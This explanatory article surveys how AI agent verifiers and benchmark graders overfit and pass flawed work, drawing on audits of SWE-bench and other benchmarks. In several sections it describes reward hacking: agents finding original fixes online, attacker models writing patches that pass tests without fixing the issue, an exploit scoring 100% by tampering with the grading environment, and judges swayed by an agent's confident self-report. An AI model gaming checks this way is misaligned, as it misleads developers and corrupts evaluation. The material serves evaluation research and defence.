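# Verifier overfitting in agent systems: how reviewers and graders come to pass flawed work

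## What is a verifier in an agent system, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

In an AI agent system, a verifier is any component that decides whether the agent's output is acceptable. The agent is a language model that takes a request, then runs in a loop, calling tools such as a terminal or a web browser and reading the results until it stops. Agents now produce more work than people can read, so software does much of the checking. This software may be a suite of tests, a second language model, or tests that the agent wrote for itself. A verifier overfits when its verdicts match its designers' judgments on the cases they built it from, but match them much less often on new work.

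The fault matters because the verifier is usually the last check. An output that fails often gets another attempt or a second look, but a flawed output that passes goes into a product, a leaderboard or the training data of the next model.

### One task, from request to verdict

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a small coding task in which an agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. A harness, the software that runs the model as an agent and manages its tool calls, gives the agent the repository and the request. The agent opens the authentication files, edits one, runs some tests and stops. It produces a patch, which is the changed lines of code, and a trajectory, which is the record of its messages, reasoning and tool calls.

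The verifier then tests the patch by submitting an empty password and a null one, and the patch passes only if the system rejects both. Anthropic's example adds more checks for illustration, including a scan for security faults, a check that the security log recorded a blocked login, and a language model that scores code quality. In practice, according to Anthropic, coding evaluations usually rely on unit tests and a quality rubric. The tests check the state that the agent left behind, which can differ from what its final message reports. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the verifier checks whether the database contains a reservation.

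When training is done at scale, a pipeline often writes the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the one used for Alibaba's Qwen models. It starts from a GitHub pull request, a change that the developers of a real project proposed and merged. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and builds a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script counts as valid if it fails on the broken repository and passes on the repaired one. Otherwise, an agent revises the script until it meets both conditions.

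The finished verifier has been checked on only two cases, the original bug and the one fix that the maintainers happened to merge, so its verdict on any other patch an agent submits is untested. The Qwen Team acknowledges that the procedure ensures the tests run and can tell those two cases apart, but does not guarantee that they match the instruction. It also notes that what the maintainers wanted may depend on offline discussions or project conventions that never reached the test file. The verifier's intended target is what the maintainers wanted, as distinct from what the script measures.

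Benchmarks use the same method with some refinements. SWE-bench Verified, also built from GitHub issues, passes a patch only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the existing ones. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep building on their own earlier code, runs its tests in a separate container on a copy of the agent's workspace, and scores 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Where a step asks for faster code, the score is 1 only if the output is correct and the code beats a reference speed, and 0 otherwise.

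### The kinds of verifier

An executable check is code that runs an agent's output, or inspects the state the agent left, and applies a fixed rule. These checks are fast and cheap to run, but they can reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a grader that expected 96.124991… marked "96.12" as wrong. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

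An AI judge is a language model that is given the request and the patch and asked whether the patch is acceptable. It can assess qualities that are hard to write a test for, such as the tone of a reply to an angry customer. Its verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic recommends calibrating it closely against human experts.

A trained verifier is a model trained on labeled outputs to score new ones. In coding, its appeal is speed. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as a bottleneck in training agents, and trained verifiers as one way around it, since they rate an agent's work without running the hidden tests (those the agent is not supposed to see).

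Some work has no single right answer to test for. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies investment-banking tasks in which the agent delivers spreadsheets and slides. Experts have written between 67 and 128 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a rubric grader marks each one met or unmet. The paper compares graders that reach these marks in different ways. AutoRubric gives a language model the trajectory and never opens the files. Archipelago first extracts the contents of the changed files. The paper's own system, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the spreadsheet itself and chooses what to check for each criterion.

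That makes Gandalf a reviewer agent as well, and the categories often overlap like this. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a more elaborate reviewer, in which six language-model roles extract the claims in a finished run, turn them into checks, run those checks and review the evidence. In one case, a benchmark had rewarded a program that broke the stated acceptance condition, and the reviewer saved a counterexample that anyone can run.

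A verifier can also be a test that the agent wrote itself. The agent that fixed the login bug may have written a test for its own fix, and the harness may accept the patch because that test passes. The test can repeat any misunderstanding the agent had about the request. *VerifierBench* (2026) had agents write verifiers for given tasks and found that some agents tried their verifiers only on solutions that the verifiers accepted anyway.

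*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concluded that a verifier's kind is a poor guide to how strict it is. Whether a verifier errs by accepting bad work or rejecting good work depends on what exactly it checks and who built it.

### What people do with a verdict

A verifier's verdict can determine whether work is released, such as whether a patch goes into the product or a customer gets a refund. It can select one of several attempts, as when an agent tries a login fix ten times and a reviewer chooses the best. It can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behavior more frequent, or count toward a benchmark score.

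*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, gives a slightly different list of uses, including selecting training data and stopping a dangerous movement before it happens. Its observation that a single verifier error reaches every use, and looks like a correct result in each, also applies here. The uses differ in whether anything searches for the error. Mistakes in a fixed set of recordings tend to average out, but training pushes a model toward the outputs that the verifier wrongly scores high, so one rare blind spot can be enough to make the score useless.

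### Error rates, and what they leave out

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier passes. A false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Each rate has its own denominator:

$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{output wrong}), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{output correct})$$

A common summary combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Youden's index, J, is the share of correct outputs that a verifier passes minus the share of wrong outputs that it passes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe noisy graders in training. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a verifier that passes wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

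Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Both error rates are 10%, so J is 0.8. The verifier passes 180 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, so 31% of the 260 outputs it passes are flawed, even though J is fairly high.

The reason is simply that wrong outputs outnumber correct ones four to one. If a share $p$ of the outputs is correct, the flawed share of what passes is

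$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{(1-p)\,\text{FPR} + p\,(1-\text{FNR})}$$

If the same verifier checks a stronger agent that gets 800 of 1,000 outputs right, it passes 720 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, so less than 3% of the accepted work is flawed. If the task is so hard that only 20 outputs are right, the same verifier passes 18 of those and 98 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted work is flawed.

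*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a verifier helps by taking its precision, the share of passed outputs that are correct, and subtracting the accuracy of the model that produced them. In the first example, that is 69% minus 20%, a gain of 49 points. If all 1,000 outputs were attempts at one task, a system that retried until the verifier accepted would raise its accuracy from 20% to 69%, and allowing more attempts would not raise it further.

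J doesn't distinguish between rejecting correct outputs and passing wrong ones. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct outputs and passes no wrong ones has a J of 0.8, and so does one that passes every correct output and 20% of the wrong ones. On the original 1,000 outputs, the first verifier passes no flawed work, but 160 of the 360 outputs that the second passes (44%) are flawed. Any report on a verifier should therefore include both error rates.

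The rates also don't show which outputs a verifier gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what an output looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. Bugs in verifier code produce systematic errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that each class of bug let through a recognizable family of wrong answers, so a verifier with a low overall error rate can still almost always accept one particular kind of mistake.

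Measuring either rate also requires knowing which outputs are correct. In the banking study, two practicing bankers independently judged every criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. When experts disagree that often, a difference of one or two percentage points between verifiers may mean little.

Some papers swap the usual meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". Dücker and colleagues treat "criterion unmet" as the positive class, since finding unmet criteria is the hard part. In their tables, a false positive is a criterion that the grader wrongly rejected, and a false negative is one that it wrongly passed. Their counts for Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, give a false positive rate of 6.8% in their sense. The rate in the usual sense, the share of unmet criteria that Gandalf passed, is 13.8%. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would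 think the grader about half as lenient as it is. J is 0.79 under either convention because it weights the two rates equally.

### What it means for a verifier to overfit

"Verifier overfitting" has no settled definition. In ordinary machine learning, the standard definition, given in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting* (2020), is that an algorithm overfits when the model it selects has a higher true error, over all the cases it might meet, than its error on the training data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) instead applies the word to test sets that developers reuse over many submissions. In that paper, a test set overfits by ε if, for at least one submission, the result on the test set differs from the true result by more than ε.

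Verifiers can suffer from both because people train them and also reuse them. A workable definition for either case is that a verifier overfits when it agrees with the intended judgment on the cases used to build, tune or train it, but much less often on new work. There is no agreed threshold for how large that gap must be.

The definition is also looser than the textbook one because it doesn't strictly separate overfitting from distribution shift, which is a change in the kind of case. Textbooks usually assume that new cases resemble the old ones and treat such a change as a separate problem. In agent systems the two problems are hard to tell apart, because the models, tools and tasks keep changing. Wan and colleagues make the same point about robots when they say that an agreement rate holds only for the kind of behavior on which it was measured.

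*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) includes a measurable case of verifier overfitting. The researchers needed an AI judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how faithfully generated text expressed a given set of facts. They labeled 540 outputs by hand and, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, repeatedly revised its prompt to bring its ratings closer to theirs. DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), reached 0.555 on those 540 outputs but was only 0.350 on 108 outputs not used in the tuning. Kimi K3, with the same final prompt, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second.

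The researchers took the drop in DeepSeek's agreement as a sign of overfitting. The comparison with Kimi supports this, since Kimi handled the held-out outputs as well as the earlier ones, so they are unlikely to have been much harder. Still, 108 outputs is a small sample, and DeepSeek's agreement was mediocre to begin with. The choice of judge also affected the study's estimate of how much less faithfully models write when the facts they receive are false. The effect was three to four times as large by DeepSeek's ratings as by Kimi's.

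### Two faults that look the same from outside

A check can also be too weak from the start. *Veritas* (2026) describes a task in which a program has to locate damage in a plate. One agent-written verifier tested only whether the program could be called and returned output of the right form, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the center of the plate. This verifier would have been wrong about the first bad program anyone tried, so the problem was not a failure to generalize to new cases. A better verifier put damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

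An agent can also get around a sound check. The Qwen Team calls reward hacking, raising the score without doing the intended task, a special case of false positives. Ordinary false positives come from tests that are incomplete or don't match the task, whereas reward hacking comes from how the agent passed, for example by finding the project's original fix on the internet. When the team reviewed its own training runs, those in which the agent retrieved such material passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The tests in those runs may have been good and the submitted code correct. A pass of this kind is still a false positive if the goal was to test whether the agent can debug, which it has not shown, but not if the goal was only to fix the bug.

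Someone who sees only outputs and verdicts can't tell these causes apart, because in each case work has passed that should not have. Distinguishing them requires the cases used to build the verifier, fresh labels from people, and the trajectory, and outsiders seldom have any of these. Sometimes even full access does not settle the question. Suppose a patch for the login bug rejects empty and null passwords but accepts a password made of spaces. One engineer might say that the two tests were always too weak, and another that they overfit the two examples in the bug report. Both views would be reasonable. The working definition favors the second engineer, provided that the tests agreed with their designers on every case the designers had.

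*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows that a verifier can appear to decay because the agent has improved, so watching a verifier over time does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose a patch for the login task must close the hole and still let ordinary users log in, but the verifier checks only whether the hole is closed. Early on, 80 of every 100 failed patches leave the hole open, and the verifier catches those 80. After training, the agent nearly always closes the hole, so 90 of every 100 failed patches are ones that lock ordinary users out, and the verifier catches only the other 10. An audit against the full task would show the share of failures caught falling from 80% to 10%, although the verifier has not changed. Retraining the verifier on the agent's latest work could make matters worse, because that work includes very few open holes to learn from.

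An improving score can be just as misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the harness filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system tracked only that number, so it promoted the prompt with no rubric.

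### How a verifier comes to overfit

The most familiar way for a verifier to overfit is through training on labels. A trained verifier can learn features that merely accompanied correctness in its examples. *Before the Rollout Ends* found that learned scorers can be sensitive to a change of agent or harness.

Similarly, an AI judge's prompt that is tuned on a few cases may come to fit those cases and little else. The examples in the prompt can also bias the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples skewed toward acceptance inflated measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, although the answers being judged stayed the same.

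Developers learn a little from every published score about what passes, so when the same checks are used repeatedly, information about them gradually gets into the system.

Checks can also change along with the work they judge, for example when a model in training uses its own majority answer as the answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite one such run in which the reward kept rising while the share of accurate rewards fell steeply.

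## How often do benchmark graders pass wrong work, and why?

Verifier errors are easiest to look for in benchmarks, because the tests, a reference solution and the runs that passed are often public, and outsiders can recheck the verdicts. In audits since 2025, the share of passing work judged wrong ranges from under 1% to just over half. The range is wide partly because some benchmarks pass more wrong work than others, and partly because auditors disagree about what counts as wrong.

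### SWE-bench Verified, from screening to retirement

SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. For each task, its grader runs the tests that came with the project's own fix, known as the gold patch. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. According to *Veritas*, the developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% in total. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

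OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists the problems behind that screening: overly specific tests, vague task descriptions, and environments in which tests failed spuriously. All three make a capable model look worse than it is, but the screening also missed some tests that were too weak, which make a model look better than it is.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that 26 of the 500 tasks had weak tests. They had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had already passed. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were too weak. On the 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. The team also fixed an error in how the grader read test results. Together, the two corrections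 exposed 169 wrong patches, affected about a quarter of the leaderboard's entries and moved the agent devlo from second place into a tie for first.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. When the researchers ran every available test file on the passing patches of three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then generated tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Extrapolating, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had raised the agents'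 scores by a little over six percentage points.

Both studies started from patches that agents had submitted without being told to cheat. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The study found that an attacker could get a known-incorrect patch accepted on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey.

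In the first version of the study, 14 of 49 tasks seemed to accept a wrong patch. Rajan later compared every passing patch with the gold patch and found that on three of the 14 tasks the supposed exploit was the correct fix. The corrected rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 22.4%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labeled as the fix to avoid. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 reached 32.0%.

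"Wrong" is defined broadly in these rates as behaving differently from the gold patch on at least one tested input. If only inputs that the issue describes count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks also come from just two of the 12 projects.

Rajan then tried to fill the gaps in the tests by having a model write more. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch, so adding them would have made the grader reject correct work. In one run without a check against the gold patch, an AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight weak tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

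OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, mostly for reasons other than weak tests. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and reported serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a good fix that uses another name fails.

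The second reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some original fixes. The two problems compound each other, because a model that can reproduce a fix can also supply the names that the strict tests require but the task doesn't state. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

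OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation made five months earlier. Weak tests were again a minority of the problems. The agent-assisted review named them as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the human reviewers in 9.4%. The maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks. Rajan could still get a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

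### Grading answers that are known to be wrong

An auditor can test a grader with answers of known quality instead of waiting for agents to fail. *Veritas* did this with the official graders of six benchmarks, to get trustworthy verdicts for scoring its own verifier-writing system. Where a benchmark supplied a reference solution as a list of actions, the paper created near-misses by dropping one action or changing one value, and equivalents by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup. A sound grader should pass every equivalent and reject every near-miss, as well as any run that does nothing.

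On τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline and a bank, the graders for 89 of 146 tasks made no errors. On 33 others, they caught only about half of the near-misses. The remaining 24 are airline tasks in which the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of these, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

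Agents' Last Exam has a separate grading program for each task, and the *Veritas* team audited 82 of them, about 43,000 lines of code. One AI agent read the code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. The researchers then wrote counterexamples for 70 of these and ran them against the real graders. They confirmed 36 defects, spread over 27 tasks, and refuted two. Almost all the others were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup.

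The 27 tasks therefore include graders that reject correct answers as well as graders that accept wrong ones. Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 described a grader that was too lenient and 29 described one that was too strict. One grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every sale to "unknown customer".

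*Veritas* considers DeepSWE's tests, which were written by hand to accept any working implementation, the strongest graders it examined. Even so, on 36 of 106 tasks they gave full marks to the gold patch with one block of changes removed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science had lower rates, with confirmed false positives on 6 of 33 usable tasks and 3 of 39, respectively. Those wrong answers were made with generic edits, such as emptying a file or multiplying a number by 1.1, which are a weaker test of a grader than edits designed around its code.

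A benchmark whose graders withstand deliberate attacks can still miss ordinary mistakes. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan gave an AI agent an hour per task to get a wrong answer accepted, and the agent failed on all 61 tasks that finished. But corrupting the reference answers in simple ways exposed loose graders on 5 of 40 tasks. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it passed tables whose key results had become "not a number".

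### Where the errors come from

The most familiar cause is a requirement that no test checks. In one SWE-bench task from seaborn, a plotting library, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in either of its two inputs, but the original test uses data with missing values in both. Yu and colleagues found an agent's patch that removed the missing values from each input separately, then raised an error if the lengths no longer matched. The patch passed the test but would have failed on data with a missing value in only one input. Of all the causes, this is the closest to overfitting, because the tests gave the wrong result only for a fix that differed from the maintainers' own.

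Graders can also miss side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs and added one unrequested change to each. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to ask coworkers for their share of a dinner bill, and the correct run sends three payment requests. When Abrich sent one of them twice, the run still passed because the grader matches requests to people without counting the requests. Across 48 tasks, repeating the last action produced six false positives, all from two task templates, and a separate check of the database confirmed the extra change in each. Adding one count check per template made the graders reject all six duplicates and still pass the correct runs.

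WorkArena, which tests agents on business software in a browser, uses a script in the web page to detect any change to a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase this information. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Running it after every field caught many of these changes, but it still missed the extra field if it was filled in last and was a text field or a link to another record.

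Neither grader wrongly passed a run in which Abrich had left out requested work or entered a wrong value, so both were much better at confirming the requested change than at noticing an extra one. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, and the counts don't show how often agents make such mistakes. But agents do duplicate actions by accident. In 29 failed runs from AppWorld's own baseline experiments, the agent made the same payment-request call twice.

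Sometimes a grader passes wrong work because it misreads the results of sound tests. SWE-bench's tests print a log, and a short script called a parser extracts each test's name and result. In one Django task, a log entry ran over two lines, and the parser recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu and colleagues found such errors in the records of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With a repaired parser, they identified 79 patches that had wrongly passed, nearly as many as the 92 they traced to tests that checked too little.

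The last cause is grading inside an environment that the agent can change. Even good tests, read correctly, give unreliable results if the agent's patch can alter the system that reports them. *Veritas* cites an exploit from the auditing project BenchJack that used this weakness to score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. Some newer benchmarks seem harder to subvert. When Rajan had an attacker target the grading system of Terminal-Bench 4.1, only one attack succeeded, by disabling a check inside a proof assistant.

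### Does a weak grader mean an inflated score?

A score of 100% without solving anything shows how badly a grader can fail, but it doesn't prove that any published score is wrong, since agents may never submit that kind of patch. To measure score inflation, auditors have to examine runs that passed in the ordinary way.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 4,487 passing runs by recent models on five coding benchmarks had followed their tasks' instructions. For each run, an AI agent split the instructions into separate requirements, looked for any that the run's patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the run's patch failed it. A second AI agent then checked each test against the instructions alone and discarded tests for anything the instructions did not ask for. At least one remaining test failed in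 1,545 runs (34.4%). One such patch ruined a compressed file by cutting off its end, but passed the benchmark because the official test checked only that the file was smaller.

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied more than 60% of the passing runs. The benchmarks differ a great deal:

| Benchmark | Runs | Passed | Passes refuted | Share of passes refuted | Implied false positive rate |
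|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the other counts, assuming that every rejected run was wrong and every pass that survived the audit was right. On SWE-bench Verified, 195 runs failed and 61 passed wrongly, so the grader passed 61 of 256 wrong patches. By this calculation, each of the five graders passes roughly a quarter of the wrong work it receives. The share of runs that were wrong differs, at about 26% on SWE-bench Verified and 74% on DeepSWE. Yao and colleagues take the high refutation rates on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon as a sign that careful test design does not remove the problem. That seems right, but the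 rates don't show that those tests are worse than the ones SWE-bench Verified inherited.

Rajan also audited passing DeepSWE runs and found a far lower error rate, with 12 wrong patches out of 1,344 (0.9%). The two audits used different runs, and Rajan looked only at the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches and left out tasks whose tests already had a fix. But the further review Rajan applied before counting a patch as wrong probably explains more of the gap. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) differed from the reference solution on something the instructions state, which is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues refuted. Two AI models then reviewed those differences independently and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12, dismissed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

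So the auditors probably found a similar amount of divergence and disagreed about how much of it matters. Task instructions are often vague enough to allow that disagreement. One DeepSWE task asks for output to a file whose path follows a colon, and it's unclear whether a patch must also handle file names that contain a colon. Yao and colleagues blame the prompt in that case, not the agent, but the two kinds of fault are hard to separate consistently. In a reduced version of their audit, they reused tests written for one run on every other run of the same task. These tests rejected 64% of the DeepSWE runs that the benchmark had passed, and the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections.

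Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound, and no person labeled any of those cases. The 43.5% comes from an AI reviewer's reading of the instructions. Until engineers label a good sample, the true rate for DeepSWE could be almost anywhere between the two. The same audit of Terminal-Bench 2 found that 4 of 142 passes were wrong, on tasks that Rajan had picked mostly because their tests looked thin.

The evidence for SWE-bench Verified is much more consistent. Removing the refuted runs lowers GPT-5.6's score by about six points, from 80.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same inflation in 2025, using much older agents, different methods and manual inspection of a sample of patches. Inflation of that size is enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard where scores are close, but it is far less than a 57.8% attack rate might suggest.

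Higher model scores on tasks with weak graders do not by themselves show that wrong work is passing, because those tasks also tend to be easier to solve correctly. Rajan compared pass rates across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, could exploit than on other tasks of the same difficulty rating. But the gap was nearly as large, 27.1 points, for all tasks on which the attacker had produced any passing patch, including correct ones. When Rajan pooled three attack runs and compared exploitable tasks with others that the attacker could pass, a modest difference remained.

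Wrong passes also end up in training data. Rajan examined 873 patches from the trajectories used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The developers had kept each patch because it passed its tests. However, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the issue describes, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong. One of these loaded 400 components instead of 589. The same kind of audit gave 5.4% for a second public training set and 2.3% for a third.

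Removing wrong passes from a score doesn't necessarily make it accurate, because graders also fail correct work. Yao and colleagues rechecked only the runs that had passed, so their 74.4% still counts a good patch as a failure if the tests rejected it. SWE-bench Verified may have many such patches, because OpenAI's audit found flaws, mostly overly strict requirements, that affect about 82 of its 500 tasks. The 74.4% could well be too low for a model that has never seen those tasks, but it could still be too high for one that remembers the original fixes.

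## What do trained verifiers and AI judges respond to besides correctness?

Besides correctness, trained verifiers and AI judges respond to how an agent describes its work, to patterns in the work of the agents they were trained on, and to gaps in the tests used to label their training data. Many judges also tend to approve, and will write long explanations of why a failed run succeeded. On familiar cases, these tendencies can look like good judgment because agents that report success have often succeeded.

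### How a trained verifier is made

Developers run agents on coding tasks that come with tests and save the trajectory and final patch of every attempt. They label each attempt correct if its patch passes the tests and incorrect if it fails. They then train a language model to predict that label from the task, the trajectory and the patch.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, followed this recipe with 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. Their model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, learned to answer YES or NO, and the verifier's score is the share of probability it gives to YES:

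$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

The trained verifier doesn't need tests to judge a patch, but it learned to predict test results, and it can do so in ways that have little to do with whether the patch is correct. It may rely on features that merely correlate with success, or learn the tests' errors along with their correct results.

### A verifier that reads only tone

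Suppose a training set has 1,000 trajectories, and the agent sounds confident in half of them. Of the confident trajectories, 80% are correct, compared with 20% of the rest. A verifier whose verdicts are based only on tone passes the 500 confident trajectories, of which 400 are correct, and rejects the other 500, of which 400 are wrong. It is 80% accurate even though it ignores the code. It would also be 80% accurate on new trajectories from the same agents, so the usual check on held-out data would not expose the shortcut.

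The same verifier now grades a new agent that always sounds confident and is right 40% of the time. It passes everything, so its accuracy falls to 40%, its false positive rate rises from 20% to 100%, and its Youden's J drops from 0.6 to 0. The verifier does worse because tone no longer indicates whether an answer is correct.

Jain and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this by training separate verifiers on reduced inputs. They measured each one's accuracy, and also how many SWE-bench Verified tasks their agent solved when the verifier picked one of its 26 attempts:

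| Input to the verifier | Accuracy | Tasks solved with its picks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Agent's thoughts removed | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

For comparison, a single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks, and a verifier that always chose a correct attempt when there was one would have reached 64.4%. Jain and colleagues conclude that their verifiers rely heavily on the agent's thoughts and other parts of the trajectory, although the patch alone determines whether an attempt is correct.

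The results support a weaker conclusion, since removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by only three points and the share of tasks solved by 1.4 points. The trajectory also contains test output and error messages, which are legitimate evidence about a patch, so a verifier that uses them isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Because each input had its own verifier, the comparison shows how much useful information the input contains, but not how the full verifier responds when a bad patch comes with a confident account from the agent. None of the runs removed the patch and kept the agent's account, which would have shown how much the account alone can influence the verdict. A more direct test would keep the patch fixed and rewrite the agent's comments.

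The paper's other evidence bears more directly on tone. Jain and colleagues took a failed attempt at a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, that the verifier had marked YES. They looked for the passages with the highest attention, the weight a language model places on earlier text as it produces the next word. In one of the top two passages, the agent listed its achievements, including that it had "ensured edge cases are handled". The other began with "Great! The fix works." High attention does not prove that these passages caused the verdict, but it is consistent with a verifier that has learned to respond to tone.

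### When the setting changes

A trained verifier can lose all its skill when the setting changes. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on real sessions between users and the coding agent OpenHands. They judged success by whether a project merged the agent's change and by how much of the agent's code survived in the merged version. Verifiers trained only on benchmark trajectories scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 45% to 48% of the time (an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48), where chance is 50%.

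The study also offers a likely reason for the drop. In benchmark runs, warning signs such as too little testing or an incomplete implementation were associated with success rates 15 to 21 points lower. In the real sessions, the same signs had weaker and less consistent effects, so a verifier that had learned to look for them would have lost much of the evidence it relied on. Some of the drop must also come from noise in the code survival measure, since users sometimes discard good code when they change their minds.

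Verifiers can also overfit to the model behind the agent, which can cause problems when that model changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues found this in verifiers trained only to predict success. They got better results when they also trained the verifier to predict 24 features of a session, such as a misunderstood request or a frustrated user. These labels come from the session itself, so all of the roughly 150,000 pieces of work had them, while only 4% had a code-survival label.

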